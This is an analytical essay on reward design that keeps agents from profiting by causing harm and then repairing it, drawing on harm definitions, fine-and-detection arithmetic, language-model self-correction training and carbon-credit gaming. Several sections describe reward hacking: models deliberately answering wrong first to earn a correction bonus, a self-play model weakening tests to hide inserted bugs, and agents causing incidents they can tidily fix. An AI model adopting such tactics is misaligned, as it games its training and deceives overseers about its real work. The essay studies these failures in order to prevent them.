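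Philosophers call it preemption when one cause does the damage before a backup can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him. In a more serious case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. An agent penalized only for counterfactual harm can do damage without penalty whenever a backup cause is present.

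Beckers and colleagues ask instead what actually caused the outcome. By their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for that person than a default level of utility.
- The action, and not some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

To test the second condition, they change the action while keeping chosen facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If that fact is kept and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the second robot did not tip over the bucket. If that fact is kept and the first robot waits, the floor stays dry, so the first robot is penalized.

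Richens and colleagues get the same result by counting harm only along chosen causal paths. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. They leave out the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's, and find that Alice harmed Bob directly. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets modelers choose the paths that give the answer they want.

Richens and colleagues reply that different questions need different paths. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2. Most people would say Alice harmed him. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Many would say she did not harm him overall. Both stories have the same causal structure, so no rule based on structure alone can distinguish them.

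They also argue that looking for actual causes leads to blaming too many people. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried. Another fires because the officer hasn't tried, and kills the soldier. Nothing the officer did could have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue attempt succeeds, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause and he appears to have harmed the soldier. The method also becomes intractable when there are many variables, because it requires checking every alternative action and every set of facts that could be held fixed, though Beckers and colleagues expect the models that people need in practice to be small.

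Another of these counterexamples matters more to a designer worried about loops. Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up no worse off than the default, so Alice did him no harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. A robot that makes a spill and mops it up before its shift ends would also avoid being charged if the designer checked the floor only at the end. The designer therefore has to judge harm while the puddle is still there. With that precaution, a search for actual causes does better than the plain counterfactual test at stopping the two robots, though it may charge some agents that could not have changed the outcome.

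### Who chooses the default

Both definitions need a default. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero under the first definition, because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues regard this as plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard for how the doctor should behave, so someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug.

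Neither side offers a general rule for choosing. Beckers and colleagues point out that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They consider it an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit.

The choice of alternatives can be just as contentious. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It assumes that Bob, who is in its driver's seat, needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him badly. Bob compares it with an early warning, which he believes would have let him avoid both the fence and the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues can show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, but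 they can't determine who is right.

Whether a cleaning robot's neglect counts as harm depends on the default. If the default is to wait, a robot that ignores the two original messes for six steps scores 0. If the default is to clean whenever there is something to clean, the same robot falls one point short at every step and scores −6λ. Cleaning is a suitable default for a robot whose job is to clean, while waiting suits one that is only passing through.

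Whoever pays for an AI agent's side effects shouldn't choose the default used to price them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing side effects against a safe default that a contract fixes beforehand, so the agent's operator can't pick the default that makes the price lowest after seeing it.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that changing the default along the way can also lead a cautious decision-maker to a bad result. Its example uses three hypothetical ways of handling latent tuberculosis and ranks six outcomes, from death to a full cure without side effects.

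| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die, five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, half are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, one-sixth are cured without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. At least two-thirds of its patients would then be worse off than with no treatment.

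Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead. If the outcomes score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. But for the robot, comparing averages counts spills and cleanings equally, so honest cleaning and the loop tie again. Keeping one default throughout also prevents the circle, because it gives each option a single score, and the designer can still keep the extra charge.

### Estimating harm from data

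Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial usually gives only a range for the harm. The share of patients who die with a treatment but would have lived without it can't exceed either the share who die with it or the share who survive untreated. For treatment 2, those shares are 20% and 50%, so the harm is at most 20%.

When nobody knows the true causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest charging the agent for this upper limit. This makes the agent at least as cautious as the designer intended, but it can also make it far too cautious. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but it has the same survival rate as the other treatment and therefore the same upper limit. Both treatments then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so with λ above 1.5 the agent would leave everyone untreated.

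Better information narrows the range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people whom an intervention makes worse off, and shows that these limits narrow as researchers can sort people by more characteristics. Suppose a blood test could identify the half of patients in Richens and colleagues' example who would recover on their own. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of them and can't harm the other half, because the disease would have killed them anyway, so the total harm is exactly 10%.

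In some studies, a trial combined with records of what patients chose for themselves can also identify the harm exactly. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that in such a case, once a doctor knows which treatment a patient intended to take, either harm or benefit is impossible for that patient. The doctor can then treat the patients whom treatment can't harm and leave the others untreated, without having to weigh harm against benefit.

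Other methods fill the gap with assumptions. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between a person's outcomes under two actions. Suppose one action improves the outcome by 1 on average compared with the other, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 under both. Their formula for normally distributed outcomes gives a harm rate of about 24% if the correlation is zero and about 1% if it is 0.9. Because the correlation can't be determined from data, they advise trying a range of values. An agent's penalty could therefore vary about twentyfold depending on the correlation assumed.

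*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) identifies a case where weaker assumptions are enough. It studies systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. Such a system causes harm when an expert who would have answered correctly without the list answers incorrectly with it.

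They first assume that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert to miss the right one. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the expert would have been right without it and the list leaves out the right answer. Researchers can count such cases from the experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. Nobody can check the assumption for individual experts, but experiments can check a weaker version about average success, which still limits the harm. They use these results to keep average harm below a chosen level, and find a trade-off between harm and accuracy in data from two studies with human participants.

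Charging an agent only for harm it expected to cause is also hard. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent correctly predicts the results of its decisions. They prove that its behaviour still reveals only a range for how much harm it believes it does. An agent that prescribes treatment 2 and knows both survival rates might believe that it harms nobody, or that it harms one patient in five.

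### Fines and the chance of tracing the harm

In practice somebody has to trace each harm to its source, and will sometimes fail. Suppose an agent earns b for each repair, and causing a harm and repairing it costs k. With probability q, an investigator traces the harm to the agent, which then gets no payment for the repair and pays a fine c. On average the loop earns

(1 − q)b − qc − k,

which is negative when

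q > (b − k) / (b + c).

A larger fine can make up for weaker tracing, but it also penalizes honest agents more when they are wrongly blamed. The table uses b = 1 and k = 0, omits the cost of honest repairs, and is based on a hypothetical investigator who wrongly blames the agent for one honest repair in ten.

| Fine | Chance of tracing needed to make the loop unprofitable | Average pay for an honest repair |
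|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible: the loop breaks even with perfect tracing | 0.9 |
| 1 | Above 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Above 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Above 0.1 | 0 |

The first row describes rules, including some legal and medical ones, that deny payment to whoever caused the harm. In the last row, the fine deters an agent even when its chance of being caught is only slightly above one in ten. But honest repair no longer earns a net reward, so the agent will stop doing it if it takes any effort.

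Let f be the chance of wrongly blaming an honest repair. Ignoring costs, honest repair is profitable when f is below b/(b + c), and the loop loses money when q is above that value. So a suitable fine exists whenever the investigator blames guilty agents more often than innocent ones. If q is 0.5, f is 0.1 and b is 1, any fine between 1 and 9 works. At a fine of 4, the loop loses 1.5 on average and an honest repair earns 0.5. Doubling both the payment and the fine would raise honest pay to 1 and keep the loop unprofitable. But if q and f are both 0.1, no fine can deter the loop and keep honest repair profitable.

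The definition of harm affects both numbers. A plain counterfactual test misses the two robots with the bucket, which lowers q. A search for actual causes detects them, but it may also attribute harm to agents in the position of the drowning soldier's officer, which raises f. Charging for the largest harm consistent with the data catches every harmful treatment but also penalizes harmless ones. A designer choosing among these tests needs to know how often each kind of case occurs, which will differ between a hospital and a canteen.

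The fine should apply to a spill whether or not the robot cleans it up. If the investigator looks into a mess only when a robot claims the reward for cleaning it, a robot that has spilled something by accident does best to leave the puddle alone. At b = 1, c = 4 and q = 0.5, the robot loses 1.5 on average by claiming the reward and nothing by walking away. If the fine applies either way, cleaning adds (1 − q)b to the robot's score, or 0.5 here, though the robot may still gain by hiding the spill. This incentive to clean shrinks as tracing improves. With perfect tracing it disappears, and the designer needs to set a higher fine for a puddle that the robot leaves than for one that it cleans up.

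## Training models to correct errors without rewarding the errors

Penalties work only as well as somebody can trace harm to its source. Another approach avoids tracing by keeping the reward for repairs but changing which choices it reinforces. Training by reward makes an agent more likely to repeat the choices that came before a reward. Suppose the robot spills something at one step and receives a reward of 1 for cleaning it up at the next. Ordinary training credits that reward to both choices, so the robot learns to spill as well as to clean. If training credits each reward only to the choice made at the same step, the reward for cleaning doesn't reinforce spilling.

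This rule meets all three requirements for a good scheme if a small effort penalty is added to break the tie between spilling and waiting. Like the path-specific objective, it needs no penalty for abandoned spills, because it never adds up rewards over a whole course of action.

Language models that correct their own answers are the main test of the idea, because developers want to reward a model for correcting errors it made itself.

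### When a wrong first answer pays

Suppose a model answers a question and can then revise its answer. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second answer. To encourage real corrections, the designer adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α is positive. The model gains α for turning a wrong answer into a right one and loses α for the reverse.

A bonus of α for correcting a wrong first answer gives a model that knows the right answer a reason to get it wrong first, just as a pupil graded on improvement between drafts has a reason to put mistakes in the first draft. If the designer otherwise rewards only the second answer, two right answers earn 1 and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, so the deliberate error raises the reward by α. If the designer rewards both answers, two right answers earn 2 and a wrong answer followed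 by a right one still earns 1 + α, so the deliberate error changes the reward by α − 1, which is a gain only when α is above 1.

| First answer, second answer | Only second rewarded, α = 0.5 | Both rewarded, α = 0.5 | Both rewarded, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 | −9 |

At α = 10, a deliberate error increases the total reward even if the model then finds the right answer only one time in five. The bonus resembles a potential-based difference but omits the change from no answer to the first answer. If the designer also added a reward of αr₁ for that change, correcting a deliberate error would only regain the bonus lost by making it.

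### How SCoRe kept the bonus away from the first answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a bonus of 10 in SCoRe, a method described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They were worried about the opposite failure. Models trained in the ordinary way to give a good second answer learned to give the best first answer they could and then leave it alone. On the training questions this scores as well as learning to correct, but it doesn't help with new questions that the model gets wrong.

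SCoRe has two stages. In the first stage, training rewards only the model's second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The penalty keeps the model making ordinary errors that it can practise correcting. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds the bonus.

Whether the bonus encourages deliberate errors depends on how much of the second answer's reward training credits to the first. With a discount factor γ, the first answer gets credit for

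r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)].

If the second answer is going to be right, a right first answer earns a total reward of 1 + γ and a wrong one earns γ(1 + α), where γ is the weight on the second answer's reward and α is the bonus for correcting an error. Making the error therefore changes the total by γα − 1. Kumar and colleagues credited each answer only with its own immediate reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0, so a deliberate error always reduced the total by 1. With α at 10, any γ above 0.1 would have made a deliberate error earn more than a right first answer.

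They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again collapsed into not correcting its answers. That run doesn't test whether models learn to make deliberate errors, because such an error would have reduced the reward by 0.2. A better test would keep γ at 0.8 and raise α to 10, so that the error would increase the reward by 7.

With γ at 0, the bonus only makes the second answer count eleven times as much as it would otherwise. The first answer's reward, r₁, is already fixed when the model gives its second answer. After a right first answer, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. The gap is 11 in both cases, compared with 1 without the bonus.

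The penalty for moving the first answer away from the original model could not have prevented deliberate errors by itself, because its weight was only 0.01 in the stage with the bonus. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 99% of the time. A model that always got it wrong would diverge from the original by at least ln 100, or about 4.6, and so incur a penalty of about 0.05. If training had credited the bonus to the first answer without a discount, the error would have raised the reward by 9.

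The results on MATH, a set of competition math problems, fit this account. Kumar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both with the full method and with parts of it removed.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| On single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% |

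The model's first answers were as good with the bonus as without it, which suggests that the bonus did not teach it to make errors on purpose. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, another model's second answers improved from 56.7% to 64.6% correct, while its first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

### A report of the exploit

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes the exploit as degrading the first answer so that there is always something to correct, and reports that it "is real and has been observed in this codebase". The paper doesn't report how often this happened or under which reward, so it is evidence that training can produce the behaviour, but not that it does so easily.

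One method trains a model to keep a right answer when somebody argues against it and to give up a wrong one. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer in a separate context, judges that case, and then gives a final answer. Training never rewards the opposing case, but it treats the first and final answers as one sequence, so the reward for a good final answer also reinforces the first answer, even if it was wrong.

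The safeguard is therefore the size of the rewards. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1, and a correct ruling on the opposing answer earns 0.4. The reward for the final answer doubles if the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong, because the model had to find the right answer itself. A model that gives two right answers and a correct ruling earns 2.4. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong, then corrects it and rules correctly, it earns 1.4 when the opposing answer is right and 2.4 when the opposing answer is wrong, which is no more than it would earn by answering honestly.

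One variant removed that safeguard by cutting the reward for a right first answer to 0.5 and adding 0.3 for a correction the model made unaided. Honest answers then earned 1.9, and a deliberate error followed by such a correction earned 2.7. Even so, 70.6% of the model's first answers were right, compared with 71.0% under the standard reward, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single training run, but it shows that a model does not always learn to make deliberate errors when the reward favors them. A likely reason is that the model seldom produced this sequence during training. When the first and opposing answers were both wrong, the model trained with the standard reward found the right one only about 4% of the time.

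To check for the exploit, Abbasloo and Cheng compared the accuracy of first answers at matched points in training and found no drop. This check is informative because the first prompt contains no sign that a challenge will follow, so a model that had learned to make errors on purpose could not limit them to the cases where one does.

They call this a control rather than a result, since training raised first-answer accuracy in every version they tried. A general improvement could mask a few deliberate errors, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish deliberate errors from honest ones. The most useful comparison is with a model trained only to answer correctly, because its training gives it no reason to make errors. On nine benchmarks, that model's first answers were right 54.1% of the time when training started from Qwen3-8B and 37.0% when it started from Gemma-2 9B. Their own method reached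 55.6% and 36.9%, so deliberate errors on a large scale are unlikely.

The choice of training questions may also have helped. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the 476 of 2,629 questions that the original Qwen3-8B answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts. This removed the easy questions, on which a model can most safely discard a right answer because it can expect to find it again. The model also had plenty of real errors to correct, like the robot in a room with six messes.

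Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe, again with α = 10, and the Gemma-2 9B result is harder to interpret. SCoRe's first answers were right only 32.9% of the time, about four points below the other trained versions, and the three runs differed widely. Deliberate errors would produce such a gap, but so would SCoRe's first stage, which took up half the training and gave no reward for first answers. About 5% of the first answers in training also failed on format. The paper describes the rewards as given per turn, "with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each answer kept its own reward, or that the second answer's reward also counted in full towards the first. Under the second reading, a deliberate error would have raised the first answer's credit from 2 to 11. Qwen3-8B showed no such gap in first-answer accuracy.

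### Could ordinary chat training have the same effect?

A more speculative worry is that chat models learn to make small mistakes in one message to earn credit for correcting them in the next. There is no direct evidence for this.

The usual way of training on conversations should not teach a model to make mistakes so that it can correct them. A human or AI judge compares several candidates for the latest reply, and training reinforces only that reply. Any mistake the reply corrects is in an earlier message, which training does not reinforce. Even if judges overrate corrections, the model learns to correct the mistakes it finds, and training gives it no incentive to make them.

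The hypothesis therefore requires an effect that builds up over several rounds of training. This could happen if developers use a model's own messages to build the conversations for the next round. If the model tends to make mistakes, the new conversations will contain more of them, and replies that correct mistakes will have more chances to earn reward. Over many rounds, selection could favour an error-prone style even if it scored badly in the first.

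As an invented example, suppose a careful reply scores 1, a sloppy one scores 0.8, and a quarter of the model's replies are sloppy, so a quarter of the next round's conversations contain a mistake. If only sloppy replies correct mistakes, and each correction adds a bonus b, their average score is 0.8 + 0.25b. This exceeds the careful replies' score only if b is above 0.8, which would make a correction worth nearly as much as a good reply. If careful replies correct mistakes too, both kinds get the bonus and sloppy replies stay 0.2 behind in every round. So the hypothesis depends on judges giving large bonuses for corrections that a careful model would not make, such as fussy or needless ones.

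Selection between rounds can reward influence even when the training within each round does not, as happened in the simulated recommender. Such a loop can arise without anyone planning it, so developers who train on a model's output have reason to track how many mistakes that output contains from one round to the next.

### One role breaks the code and another repairs it

Some developers want a model to cause damage because repairing it is useful practice. They can assign causing the damage and repairing it to separate roles, so that the reward for the repair doesn't apply to the decision to cause the damage.

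In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first released in December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues did this with a single model that trains against itself. In one role, the model inserts a bug into working software and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. In the other, it sees the tests that the bug should have failed and tries to repair the code, usually eight times per bug. The system restores the original test files before scoring a repair, so the model can't pass by editing them.

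Each repair attempt receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The role that inserts bugs receives −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid bug, it receives −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Successful repairs out of eight | Reward for inserting the bug | Average reward per repair attempt |
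|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

Separating the rewards matters because the same network inserts and repairs the bugs. If training credited the insertion with its own reward plus those of all eight repair attempts, the highest-scoring bug would be a trivial one that every attempt repairs, with a total of −0.8 + 8 = 7.2. A hard bug that only one attempt repairs would total 0.775 − 6 ≈ −5.2. Crediting each role only with its own reward reverses that order, because the insertion then earns 0.775 for the hard bug and −0.8 for the trivial one.

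The repairing role could also fail on purpose to get more bugs to fix, because the system turns some failed repairs into new bugs. The scoring removes this incentive, since failing on purpose loses 1 point and repairing the resulting bug earns 1, for a total of 0, while an immediate repair earns 1.

The trained model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8 points more in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Training the model only to repair bugs from earlier runs worked less well, and training it only to insert bugs made it worse. The exact reward for insertion mattered little, since the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded any valid bug, however easy.

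Rewarding difficulty creates another problem, which the paper analyses in an appendix. With eight repair attempts per bug, the inserting role gets the highest average reward when each attempt has roughly a one in four chance of success. A capable enough model could write a test that passes at random with that probability, or hide a random failure in code too tangled to understand. It would then get the highest possible reward while the repairing role learned nothing. The paper recommends basing the bugs on varied real software and stopping training well before the inserting role has perfected its strategy.

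Sharing one network also means that the model practises hiding bugs from tests. It gets rewarded for this only in the inserting role, but the benchmarks measure only how well it repairs software, so they can't show whether the habit spreads to code it writes for users.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shared network. It starts with two copies of the same model, one to insert bugs and one to repair them, and trains each only on its own reward. The repairing copy earns 1 if its patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The inserting copy earns 1 if its bug is useful for training, meaning either that the repairing copy always fails to fix it and a separate teacher model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, or that the repairing copy sometimes succeeds and the teacher does better. The inserting copy earns nothing for a bug that the repairing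 copy always fixes or that neither the repairing copy nor the teacher can fix, so it has less incentive to create random, unsolvable failures.

Their earlier tests show why usefulness needs its own reward. They had the starting model attempt 63 inserted bugs four times each. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, leaving 13 with the mix of successes and failures that a model can learn from in this kind of training.

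After full training, the repairing copy solved 31.7% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, up from 27.7%. Liang and colleagues' version of Wei and colleagues' method reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with help from the teacher. The two methods also selected bugs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate networks.

### Starting from harm that has already happened

A designer can also leave the cause of the harm out of the training problem. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer and have already done damage. In its main example, an agent installs a routine update from a server that attackers have taken over, and the computer joins a network of hijacked machines.

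They define recovery as a sequence of actions that begins in the harmful state and ends in a safe one, and they score only that sequence. The decision to install the update comes before it, so a good recovery score cannot reinforce that decision. The robot could gain reward from its own spills because its baseline was reset at each shift while its total reward covered both shifts. A fresh start is safe if actions taken before it get no credit for rewards earned after it.

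A study of what makes a recovery good collected 1,130 judgments in which people compared two plans for the same incident on eight qualities, such as speed, thoroughness and avoiding new harm. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly aimed plans to thorough ones. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any single reward for good recovery will therefore conflict with the preferences of many of the people it is meant to serve.

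The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on Ubuntu computers, and used the judgments to train a model that chooses among plans an existing agent proposes. In human comparisons, the agent with this model scored 120 Elo points above the agent alone, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The agent with the model also scored 45 points above an agent that chose plans using a written list of the eight qualities, which corresponds to winning about 56% of the time.

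The model only picks among plans when the agent is in use, so no agent has yet been trained on its scores. If a developer used them to train an agent over whole working days, training could also reinforce the actions that led to the harmful state, and the agent would gain by causing incidents that are easy to clean up well. Scoring recovery alone also gives an agent no reason to avoid the bad update. SCoRe handles this better because it rewards a correct first answer separately, and a wrong one loses that reward.

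### What an agent loses without credit for later results

SCoRe gives the first answer no credit for the second. This is a two-step case of MONA, the step-by-step training method described earlier, but it leaves out the overseer's approval. As a result, nothing in SCoRe encourages a first answer that would help the second.

In the busy canteen, the robot can clean six messes with its ordinary mop, or spend a step fetching a larger one and clean ten. Cleaning earns 1 at the first step and fetching earns 0, so a robot that gets credit one step at a time will fetch the larger mop only if the overseer's approval for doing so is worth more than 1. If the overseer doesn't see the point of fetching it, the robot will clean six messes instead of ten.

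In self-correction, a wrong first draft can lead to more right answers overall. Suppose a model answers a hard question twice, and each direct attempt has a 30% chance of being right. If it starts with a rough draft instead, the draft is certain to be wrong but raises the second answer's chance to 90%. Two direct attempts yield 0.6 right answers on average, while starting with the draft yields 0.9. Training that credits each answer only with its own reward favours a direct first attempt, because the draft earns nothing.

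Crediting the first answer with the plain sum r₁ + r₂ would reward useful drafts but not deliberate errors, since two right answers earn 2 and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. But Kumar and colleagues added the bonus because plain rewards had led their model to stop correcting itself. With a large bonus, the sum rewards deliberate errors as well as useful drafts.

An overseer could approve useful drafts instead, but would have to tell them from deliberate errors, since in both cases a right answer follows a wrong one. The difference is whether the model could have answered correctly straight away. Developers can estimate this by having the original model attempt each question many times, as Abbasloo and Cheng did with 32 attempts per question when they selected their training questions. An overseer with these estimates could approve rough drafts only on questions where direct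 attempts usually fail. Because the estimates come from a frozen copy of the model, the model in training could not change them by answering badly.

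## How baselines worked in carbon credits for destroying waste gases

A carbon market has to estimate from records what a factory would have emitted without the market, and the factory often supplies those records. The market has no equivalent of a frozen copy of a model, which can serve as a baseline that the model in training can't influence.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created two such markets. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave credits to projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation gave them to projects in countries with their own emission targets. Both used the same sum:

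credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions.

One credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another gas that warms the climate equally, and its buyer may emit one tonne more. The baseline is supposed to be what the plant would have emitted without the project, which makes it a practical version of the inaction baseline. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that a factory does not harm the climate by making extra waste gas and burning it. The harm comes when another country uses the credit instead of cutting its own emissions.

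Regulators have to decide whether each project is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the credits, and how many credits it deserves. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) treat these questions separately in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, and the distinction matters a great deal for HFC-23. Burning HFC-23 brings in no money by itself, and they knew of no plant in a developing country that did it outside the CDM. The burning was therefore almost certainly additional, but some of the gas might never have existed without the credits.

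### A waste gas worth more than the product

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces roughly 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Under the Kyoto rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned.

In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, Wara (2006) worked out what this meant for a plant with a 3% waste ratio at the credit price of the time.

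| Per kilogram of HCFC-22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 0.03 kg |
| Credits for burning it | 0.351 |
| Credit revenue at €9 each | €3.16 |
| Cost of capturing and burning it | €0.09 |
| Net revenue from credits | €3.07 |
| Wholesale price of the HCFC-22 | about €1.60 |

The plant could therefore earn nearly twice as much from the waste as from the product. In the inequality for a profitable loop, b − c is €3.07 and h is the cost of making another kilogram of HCFC-22. A plant in normal business keeps that cost below €1.60. Because h is less than b − c, the plant could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made a profit.

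A plant could also make more waste per kilogram of product. Manufacturers normally try to keep this ratio low, because making HFC-23 uses energy and materials. But on Wara's figures, letting the ratio rise from 1.5% to 3% would have brought in another €1.58 per kilogram of product, about as much as the product sold for.

The Chinese government taxed this credit revenue at 65%. At a credit price of €9, the tax removed much of the incentive, but Wara calculated that above about €15 it would again be profitable to make the gas for the credits alone. He also pointed out that the tax gave the government a financial stake in the scheme. A law requiring plants to burn their HFC-23 would have made them ineligible for credits and ended the tax revenue. He estimated that burning all the HFC-23 in the developing world would cost about $31 million a year, while buyers of credits were likely to pay between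 €250 million and €750 million a year to have two-thirds of it burned.

### Limits taken from a plant's own past

The CDM's regulators saw much of this coming. They excluded new plants, and admitted only those with at least three years of operating data from 2000 to 2004. Munnings and colleagues describe how the limits then changed through successive versions of the method:

- Versions 1 and 2 multiplied a plant's current output by its lowest past waste ratio, or by 4% if that was lower. Output itself had no limit.
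- Versions 3 to 5 multiplied the plant's highest past annual output by its lowest past ratio, or by 3% if that was lower. The result was the most that a plant could be credited for in a year.
- Version 6 kept this formula but lowered the 3% to 1%.

A plant can inflate its highest past output with a single year of high production, but to inflate its lowest past ratio it would have to run wastefully in every year of the baseline period. Regulators announced the HFC-23 scheme in 2003 but counted data through 2004, so plants had time for a high-output year after the announcement.

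A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, with a ratio of waste HFC-23 to HCFC-22 of 3%, can earn 3.51 million credits a year. If it makes 12,000 tonnes in 2004, its limit rises by 702,000 credits a year for a crediting period of seven or ten years. At €9 each, the extra credits are worth €6.3 million a year. The plant has to keep making the extra 2,000 tonnes to collect them, but making that HCFC-22 and burning the waste gas costs at most about €3.4 million a year, even if none of the extra HCFC-22 sells.

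Wara looked for signs of both kinds of inflation at the first 11 plants. Analysts had predicted that output in the developing world would grow by 33% from 2002 to 2004, but output at the participating plants grew by 50%. The average waste ratio in their baseline data was 2.99%, just under the 3% limit, while DuPont had reduced the ratio at its American plant to 1.3%.

The output figures are suggestive, though Wara acknowledged that public data couldn't separate the effect of demand for refrigerant from that of the hope of credits. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The plants' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, so they were not bunched at the limit. Munnings and colleagues report an output-weighted average of 3.2% at 12 CDM plants in 2002, before their owners knew about the scheme. The plants seem to have been wasteful already, and the credits removed their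 reason to improve.

### Plants that slowed down when the credits ran out

Better evidence came once plants were earning credits. A plant that reached its annual limit early could not earn more until the next year, so its behavior could be compared with and without the incentive.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used monitoring data from registered projects to show that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The CDM's rules appeared to be the main factor determining how much HCFC-22 the plants made. One Chinese plant, project 767, sharply cut or stopped production when it could earn no more credits. Munnings and colleagues later found similar behaviour at a plant in Mexico.

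Demand for refrigerant can't easily explain this, because there is no reason for demand to fall when a plant reaches its credit limit. But this does not show how much each plant would have produced without the CDM, because the monitoring data would look much the same whether the plant squeezed a normal year's production into the months when it could earn credits or stayed open only for the credits.

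Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group that had formally asked for the method to be revised, went further and concluded that plants were run to maximize credits. It reported that a UN panel confirmed major loopholes and that the CDM's executive board suspended the method in 2010.

Munnings and colleagues object that critics counted only the excess credits. The limits stayed fixed for years while the industry was growing, so some plants may have burned gas they would have made anyway and received no credits for it. The researchers compared the credits for 12 plants from 2006 to 2013 with three projections of what those plants would have emitted.

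| Projection without the CDM | Credited but not reduced (tonnes of HFC-23) | Reduced but not credited (tonnes of HFC-23) |
|---|---|---|
| Low: plants gradually start burning the gas anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 |
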